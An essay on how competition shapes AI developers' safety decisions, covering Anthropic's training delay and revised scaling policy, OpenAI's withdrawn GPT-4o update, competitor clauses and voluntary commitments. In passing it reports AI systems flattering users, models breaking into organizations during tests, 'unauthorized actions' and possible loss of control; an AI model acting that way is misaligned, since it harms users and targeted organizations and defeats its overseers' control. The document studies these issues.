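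The 80% is not the revenue Anthropic would lose by waiting six months. Customers move to a company's newest model when there is one, but without one, most could keep using the previous model and would have little reason to leave unless a rival had something better. If every developer waited, a six-month-old Claude would still be among the best models on sale. As in Gan's model of the race, the loss comes mainly from waiting when rivals don't.

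Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give a rough idea of what it costs an AI company to fall behind. Its revenue grew by 47%, down from about 145% in the second quarter. In thezvi's reading, customers disliked several of its new models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though a seasonal lull and problems over data retention may also have contributed to the slowdown. After Anthropic disclosed details of its finances, some investors who had valued it at about $2 trillion lowered their estimate to about $1.5 trillion.

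Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ...". Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over one that a company leaves out, so a statement like this isn't a forecast. But Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank, which it doesn't have when it advertises.

thezvi thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The core of its business plan, in his account, is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. This is the same process on which Amodei wants governments to set a speed limit.

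No fixed test determines when a model is ready. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it might get them wrong. The people making these calls often own shares in the company, so a delay they recommend may reduce their own wealth. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving employees extra votes on a few matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the people with the least money at stake get more of a say.

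A stock market listing adds further pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to keep offering better models to justify the valuations at which they hoped to list. By then OpenAI had already said that it would not list in 2026. ABC News reported that OpenAI gave its continuing safety work as the reason, but Yeni Şafak later reported that the company wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. Both reasons may be true, but when a cautious decision also suits a company's finances, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have made the same decision at a financial cost.

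### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Companies seldom explain in public how they decided to release a model. OpenAI did so in 2025, after a release went wrong.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used every week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, and it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

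The problem began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

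Before the release, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Check | What it told OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Results generally looked good |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests that could block a release | They dealt mostly with malicious users, and none tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off |

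OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release tests did not cover it. A few experienced people felt uneasy about an update that had scored well, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the experts.

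OpenAI doesn't mention a rival or a deadline in this account, so it is weak evidence about racing. It is better evidence of how a company can come to treat popularity as quality. OpenAI trained the model partly to win users' approval and then relied on that approval to decide whether to release it. The trial could therefore miss the same problems as the training, and only the expert testers were in a position to notice them.

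OpenAI responded quickly. It finished the rollout on a Friday and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials looked good. It said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

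In September 2026, OpenAI faced a similar choice and made the opposite decision. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. By then the danger was much easier to recognize, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July.

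### Days instead of months

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its newest models from months to days. Its sources linked the cut to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Automation can make some safety testing faster without making it worse. A program can ask a model ten thousand questions overnight, and spending six months on the same questions wouldn't make the model any safer. But automation speeds up only the tests that somebody has already thought of. The GPT-4o update did well on its automated tests, and the doubts came from people who had spent time using it. Testers also need time to find dangerous abilities that a model shows only when someone asks in the right way. The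 length of a test period is therefore a crude measure of its quality, but cutting it from months to days probably makes the testing less thorough.

Before Anthropic had released any model that required its third level of safeguards, some of Amodei's staff feared that a new model had reached that level. They spent almost a week on further work and concluded that it had not. The model came out slightly late, and Amodei called the delay "painful" given the competition, according to a press profile shared on Readwise. Anthropic did wait, but if a week's delay is painful, a manager would need to be very determined to delay a release for three months over a vague concern.

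### Which harms buyers can punish

Competition can reward caution too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "race to the top". Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is the experience of a chief executive with a strong motive to believe it, but the mechanism is plausible because a few thousand people in the world can do this work, and they can choose their employer.

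According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation preceded the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead.

Large customers may also care about safety. About 250 of them each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and a bank that spends that much can afford to check what it is buying. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, cheap downloadable models handled more than half of the text in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money. These buyers were willing to pay extra for Anthropic's models, but they may have been paying for better code rather than safety.

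Customers can only reward or punish what they notice. They notice wrong answers, outages and leaks of their own data, so a developer that wants their business has to prevent these. Flattery is harder to recognize as a fault. The users in OpenAI's trial liked it, and the problem became obvious only after a release to hundreds of millions of people.

Customers may not notice when an AI product harms someone else. In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking skills. According to KTVU, Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it, so for four months customers could not have held it against Google. Anthropic learned that Claude had broken into three organizations only when its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs. None of these break-ins made the products worse for paying customers. Weak protection against model theft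 doesn't make a product worse for them either, at least until someone steals the model.

Insurers could in principle identify careless developers on everyone's behalf and charge them more. But Anthropic has told investors that it may be unable to get insurance against a catastrophe, and insurers can't use prices to reward careful developers if they won't sell them policies. According to Mills, people who expect AI to become safe without a slowdown, including President Trump, point instead to the lawsuits and prosecutions a company would face if its products did harm. This threat should work best where a victim can trace the harm to one developer and the developer can afford to pay.

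Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage public trust in all of them and bring sweeping regulation, Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful developer's reputation can therefore suffer when a rival is careless, and its rivals share some of the benefit of its care.

Buyers also notice safeguards and sometimes dislike them. When Anthropic released a version of its Mythos model in June 2026, it downgraded certain requests without telling users. Users objected, and within two days the company was changing course, as Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. Their complaint was about the secrecy, so the episode doesn't show that customers would reject a safeguard they had been told about.

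Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of Claude, and in particular would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic went to court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic still listed the dispute among the risks to investors in October, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

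The military could see this restriction and punished Anthropic for it, but the company's other customers didn't follow. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in valuation during the dispute, so it could afford to lose one very large buyer, at least for a time. A developer that depended on defense contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

### What companies held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but kept models of that class from the public, partly because it considered them too good at getting past computer defenses. It released a version with guardrails about two months later. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, so holding back its best model didn't stop its growth. The company might have grown faster if it had sold Mythos immediately, but the announcement may also have helped sell its other models by showing how far ahead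 it was.

The next pauses followed accidents. After Claude's break-ins came to light in July, Anthropic paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, but only for models it had not yet released. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Some of the riskiest exercises were still on hold in September while staff reviewed them or improved the monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in the same kind of training. A company has strong selfish reasons to pause after an accident, because it doesn't want another, so these pauses are weak evidence of what it would give up to avoid a danger that has not yet embarrassed it.

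The delay Anthropic announced on November 30 is more informative, because Amodei said no incident or specific concern had prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

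Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* also reported that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If he is right, other developers' models may be easier to steal than their customers think.

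Anthropic also held back finished work. It paused the general release of some new advanced models because they had not met the standards it thought necessary, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also restricted internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

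These are real drawbacks, but they are limited. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so the 100 or so who were about to move made up around 2% of the company, though their work was probably more valuable than average. Smaller research projects continued. The company had also announced new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, so it had something new to sell while it waited. Any lost revenue will mostly come later, when the delayed model would have been on sale.

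The pace of the work also matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working at double speed could stop all its work for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before, and Anthropic was stopping only one stage of its work.

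Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model that advances its capabilities to help build a more powerful one. Amodei wants an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for such work under a law that would bind every developer, about four to six times as long as the wait his company is trying alone. He may want to see how a short wait works before adopting a longer one, but the gap also fits the theory of races closely, since one would expect it from a manager who fears losing ground.

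Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. The announcement didn't cause a sell-off, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence that investors welcomed it, since other news may have moved the price. Shareholders may also have thought that better security would protect their investment, or that six weeks was too short to matter.

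### Whether only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier

Some critics of the industry argue that a developer's good intentions hardly matter, because training a leading model takes enormous computing power and the investors and cloud companies that provide it want a return. These funders won't spend billions on a model that its developer may decide never to sell when another developer would sell it. In the critics' view, a company that puts safety ahead of profit will lose its funding and fall behind, leaving only companies that maximize profit at the frontier.

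The events of 2026 count against a strict version of this argument. Anthropic rejected terms demanded by a very powerful customer, kept its best model from the public for two months, and postponed training even though no accident had prompted the delay. It still stayed at the frontier and raised more money in its initial public offering than any company before it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead many times.

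A defender of the argument can reply that these decisions were good business, since refusing the Pentagon may have helped with recruitment and withholding Mythos may have prevented a ruinous lawsuit. This could be right, but if defenders explain every sacrifice as a way to make more money later, their claim can't be tested. The claim also becomes less worrying, because a company that withholds dangerous models to maximize profit is doing much of what its critics want.

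The argument is more convincing as a claim about limits. Anthropic could accept its delays because it had more than $100 billion in the bank, strong sales and founders whom outside shareholders can't outvote. Much of that came from commercial success, and a weaker company with the same values would have been less able to do so. Each sacrifice was also small enough to leave Anthropic among the leaders. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if caution meant permanently losing its place at the frontier or being unable to pay for computing power it had already ordered.

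Investors and employees both affect that limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that he has since been invited to speak to current employees, and that people inside the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop. A developer that ignored them might lose staff it could not replace, but if it stopped, it would still owe its suppliers. Anthropic will have to weigh some of these pressures in January, when Amodei decides whether its safety work has gone well enough to begin training.

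## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic voluntarily delayed its training run in November 2026. It had once promised to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, partly because it didn't expect its rivals to stop too. Anthropic has published each version of the promise, and the man who led the rewrite has explained it at length, so this is an unusually good case for studying how competition affects a safety commitment.

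### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) called its safety framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. "Scaling" means making models more capable through more computing power or better methods. The policy addressed catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program was at level 1. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2, because the information it gave about biological weapons was too unreliable, or too easy to find elsewhere, to add much danger. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to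 define it before training a level 3 model.

Each level came with safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to have security that would probably stop criminals from stealing it and would make theft expensive even for a government. It could release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

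Anthropic built a safety margin into its tests. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training scale that also counts better methods. It aimed for the tests to give a warning about sixfold short of the dangerous level, so a model that narrowly avoided a warning would be tested again before it became dangerous.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, has no such promise, and the company's computing contracts make a pause more expensive.

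The 2023 policy gave Anthropic very little room to use rivals as an excuse. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI and more AI would help to stop it. Otherwise, a footnote ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to justify Anthropic's own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* stressed that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

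### The race to the top

A company that can't train its next model until it has solved a safety problem has a commercial reason to solve it. Anthropic hoped other developers would adopt similar policies, so that competition would push all of them to do safety work faster, which it called a "race to the top". It also hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of every launch, and that a model reaching a danger threshold would help persuade governments to act.

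OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) retrospective on the policy. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had one by early 2026.

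METR had developed the idea and was pitching it to companies, and governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example can't fully explain why other companies adopted them. The example may still have mattered, since it is hard for a company to call a policy impractical once a competitor has adopted it.

There is better evidence that the policy changed Anthropic itself. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). To meet the level 3 standard, the company needed filters to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical or biological weapons. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and some customers complained when the filters blocked harmless requests. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have got as far without something like the policy, though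 he is less sure that the result was worth all the effort.

Karnofsky once expected companies to compete over the wording of their policies. He now thinks a few companies with committed staff will do something useful, and others will feel pressure to match whatever outsiders can see. Under this more modest theory, a race to the top does little for safeguards that outsiders can't inspect.

### How the exception grew

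In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception for rivals, which had previously required a reckless rogue state, to cover ordinary competitors. Under a footnote in the second version of its policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. As Williams and Freund note, this made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

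In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below. When it released Claude 4 Opus that May, it activated its level 3 safeguards but still had not fully defined level 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported at the time that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

Despite the footnote, many people continued to think the pause was binding. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. One reader replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and he considered the change a broken promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but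 points out that it had always been free to revise the policy.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, drops the company's promise to pause if it can't keep the risk acceptably low. It now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own list includes keeping its existing level 3 protections. The previous version required security strong enough to stop most government hackers for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. That requirement is now only on the industry list.

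Three new practices partly replace the pause:

- *A public roadmap* sets goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic will publish its progress, but says that these are "not hard commitments".
- *Risk reports* every three to six months cover the company's public models and its riskier internal ones. Anthropic has to say how dangerous they are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.
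- *External review* is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers see almost everything and publish their opinion.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the danger from other companies' models, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to get governments to act. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's independent trust must both approve the report. A director could therefore block a weak justification, but no level of risk automatically stops the work.

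Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. It gave the trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. It also now promises the full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, while the rest see a version with a few details removed.

### What Anthropic owes its competitors' example

An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out what the company will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. The commitments are the same in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8.

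| What Anthropic knows | What it has to do | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
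| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival. If Anthropic is a month ahead of a company with poor safeguards, it doesn't have a clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful, so the appendix doesn't require a delay. Mathematical models of AI races suggest that the pressure to cut corners is strongest in this situation. Anthropic has promised to wait where waiting would put it at little disadvantage, because its rivals are either far behind or also being careful.

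The company also doesn't have to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell.

"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. In version 3.4, a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The standard is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, automated research plausibly explains much of the increase, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic seems similar, but it covered only well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns AI capabilities overall.

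In April 2026, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it to. In version 3.4, it went slightly further and said it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The delay of November 2026 seems to have been a pause of this kind. Anthropic can still pause without the promise it withdrew, but if it doesn't, outsiders can no longer point to a rule that required it to.

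### How much of the change competition explains

One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

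The company also said that politics had turned against regulation, with governments caring more about economic growth and competitiveness, and safety making little progress in Washington. Finally, it said that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It cited a RAND report, which said that protection against the world's most capable government hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

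Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

Without rivals, Anthropic would still have faced ambiguous biology tests and government hackers who were hard to stop, but it could have waited for better tests and better security without losing its place. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the old security standard within two years without a pause, possibly one of several years, or something almost as drastic. He opposed such measures because he didn't believe other developers would do the same. The technical problem made the promise hard to keep, and competition made Anthropic unwilling to do what keeping it required. Politics also mattered, because a law could have made every developer wait.

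Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the policy's design. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down alone, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models hadn't crossed them. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted staff to be able to report a danger without triggering a crisis. This is a good argument for separating risk assessments from the consequences they trigger. But the pressure he describes came from what Anthropic would have lost by slowing down, and much of that loss would have come from competition.

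The timing fits Karnofsky's account better than it fits sudden pressure from rivals. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. In May 2025, the published policy still described its safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". When Anthropic made the change, it said the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops and careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen, so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do.

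Money is another possible explanation. A pause would have hurt Anthropic's revenue and its value to investors even if its rivals had been perfectly careful, and a company worried only about profit could have given the same public reasons. Karnofsky says openly that he wants to balance reducing risk against business needs. He argues that a company that ignored those needs would stop being competitive, and that other developers wouldn't copy its practices.

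Competition, including competition for revenue, probably explains most of the decision to drop the promise to pause, but much less of the other changes. Anthropic could have published roadmaps and risk reports while keeping that promise, though Karnofsky thinks the two would have worked badly together.

### Similar clauses at other developers

A competitor clause makes a developer's safety commitment depend on what rivals do, for example by letting the developer relax the commitment in response. OpenAI added one to its safety framework in April 2025. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe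 harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI.

OpenAI's managers, supervised by a board committee, decide whether those conditions hold. The duty to admit the change is still valuable because it gives critics, employees and regulators a definite moment to object.

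A year before Anthropic adopted its new position, Google DeepMind took one much like it. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model might no longer count as critical once a rival sells one that can do the same thing. The promise would then no longer apply, so Meta wouldn't have to announce an exception.

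OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In terms of Armstrong's model of a race, OpenAI promised to have no enmity toward a careful rival, and a team without enmity has no reason to skimp on safety. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success, and a company that believes it is the most responsible developer will rarely find a rival that qualifies. The charter also doesn't cover the case where several companies are equally close, which is roughly how the industry looked in 2026.

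### Whether pausing alone makes the world safer

Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In Gan's model, by contrast, one developer's restraint still achieves a little over a quarter of what a common rule would. An example with two companies shows what determines whether restraint by one developer helps.

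Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each have half the customers. Birch's model has weak safeguards. If everyone used it, the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% a year, and that chance falls in proportion as fewer people use it. Alder has finished a new model, but the safeguards it promised aren't ready. It can release the model anyway, or pause and keep offering its old model, which poses no danger.

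| Danger of Alder's new model, per customer | Alder releases it | Alder pauses and all its customers go to Birch | Alder pauses and half of them go to Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of Birch's | 6% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Three-fifths of Birch's | 8% | 10% | 7.5% |
| The same as Birch's | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |

Anthropic's argument works in the top row, where a pause sends customers from a fairly safe product to a dangerous one. In the bottom row, a pause can't do harm and will probably help. A pause reduces the risk whenever the share of customers who leave is smaller than the ratio of Alder's danger to Birch's. If Alder's model is 60% as dangerous as Birch's, the pause helps as long as fewer than 60% of Alder's customers leave.

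A promise to pause takes effect only when a company's safeguards aren't ready, which is also when its claim to be safer than its rivals is weakest. Alder may be careful in general, but its claim depends on whether this model is much safer than Birch's. The comparison with competitors that Anthropic now has to include in some risk reports is therefore the right one to ask for, although Anthropic writes the comparison itself.

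The example leaves out what happens later. Alder might lose the money and staff it needs for safety research, or its pause might alarm governments into making Birch stop too. Williams and Freund think a pause under the old policy would have been a believable warning. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate it would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money. He adds that a company is more persuasive asking for a truce while it is winning. It is too early to judge from Anthropic's training delay who is right.

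### Whether one careless company can release the others

Critics of competitor clauses fear a chain reaction. If every company's promise lapses when a rival breaks its own, the least careful company effectively decides how careful the others have to be.

Suppose Alder and Birch each earn 10 if both keep strong safeguards. If Birch drops its safeguards while Alder keeps them, Birch saves money, wins customers and earns 13. If both drop them, accidents and public anger reduce each company's earnings to 8.

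If Alder has promised to keep its safeguards whatever happens, Birch does better by dropping its own, which gets it 13 instead of 10. If Alder has said it will drop its safeguards if Birch does, Birch can expect only 8 from dropping them and does better to keep them. A conditional promise can therefore protect safety better than an unconditional one, provided Alder quickly finds out what Birch has done, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

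But suppose Birch thinks that people exaggerate the danger, and expects to earn 11 if both companies are careless. It drops its safeguards anyway, the clause releases Alder from its promise, and the public now faces two careless companies instead of one. With twelve developers, one that thinks like Birch could release the other eleven. Karnofsky rejects the idea that everyone secretly wants to slow down, because he believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, threatening to drop safeguards in response won't deter those companies.

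OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival limits the damage. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and Birch drops from 8 to 3. Under this condition, Alder may then drop to just above 3. If Birch had accepted the same condition, it could not have gone below Alder, but competition from a third company that had promised nothing could still bring both down almost to its own level.

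Whether a rival's conduct excuses a developer also depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs only one unprotected model, so if Birch already sells one, a second from Alder may add little risk. OpenAI's test of overall risk and Meta's word "uniquely" therefore have some justification when the danger is misuse. They have little when the danger is that a system escapes its maker's control, because Alder's system can do that whether or not Birch's does. A single clause that covers both kinds of danger is too generous to the developer.

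Anthropic's appendix mostly makes the company's own duties stricter when rivals behave well. If Alder and Birch both adopted it and both began with strong safeguards, each would have to keep them for as long as it could see that the other did. If both began with weak safeguards, neither would have to strengthen them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements that it could lower if rivals were careless, but now begins with looser ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind.

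Whether a policy starts from strict or looser requirements matters most when companies can't see what their rivals are doing, and Karnofsky says it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. A company without that information would have kept its strict requirements under the old policy, but keeps the looser ones under the new one. Rivals would learn more about Anthropic from the reviews its trust can now request, but Anthropic's duty to delay depends on what it can learn about them.

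## How well companies have kept their voluntary promises

Once a company rewrites a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, it can no longer break the original. Many other safety commitments have stayed in force long enough for outsiders to check whether companies kept them. The record is mixed, and it is hard to tell how much competition contributed to the failures.

### The White House commitments of 2023

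In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting their unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

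The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reason to say little about security, because details would help thieves, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. In other areas the scoring was generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them don't make any. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual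 exploitation there.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government. Companies therefore seem to keep a promise more reliably when doing so also helps them sell their products.

The companies in the fiercest race scored higher on average than the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. If competition at the frontier were the main reason for broken promises, one might expect Forum members to score lower. However, they also tend to be richer and to publish more, and some of the commitments hardly suited the other companies, since a company that mostly uses other people's models has few weights to protect.

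The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and her colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the promises when they signed.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 20 signatories, including those that joined later. Each company agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

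The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, found that most of the original 16 had not fully met the promise by then. By November, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

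The deadline may have had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by late 2025, more than half of them that year. But the companies also had a legal reason to write frameworks, because European rules that took effect in August 2025 required them.

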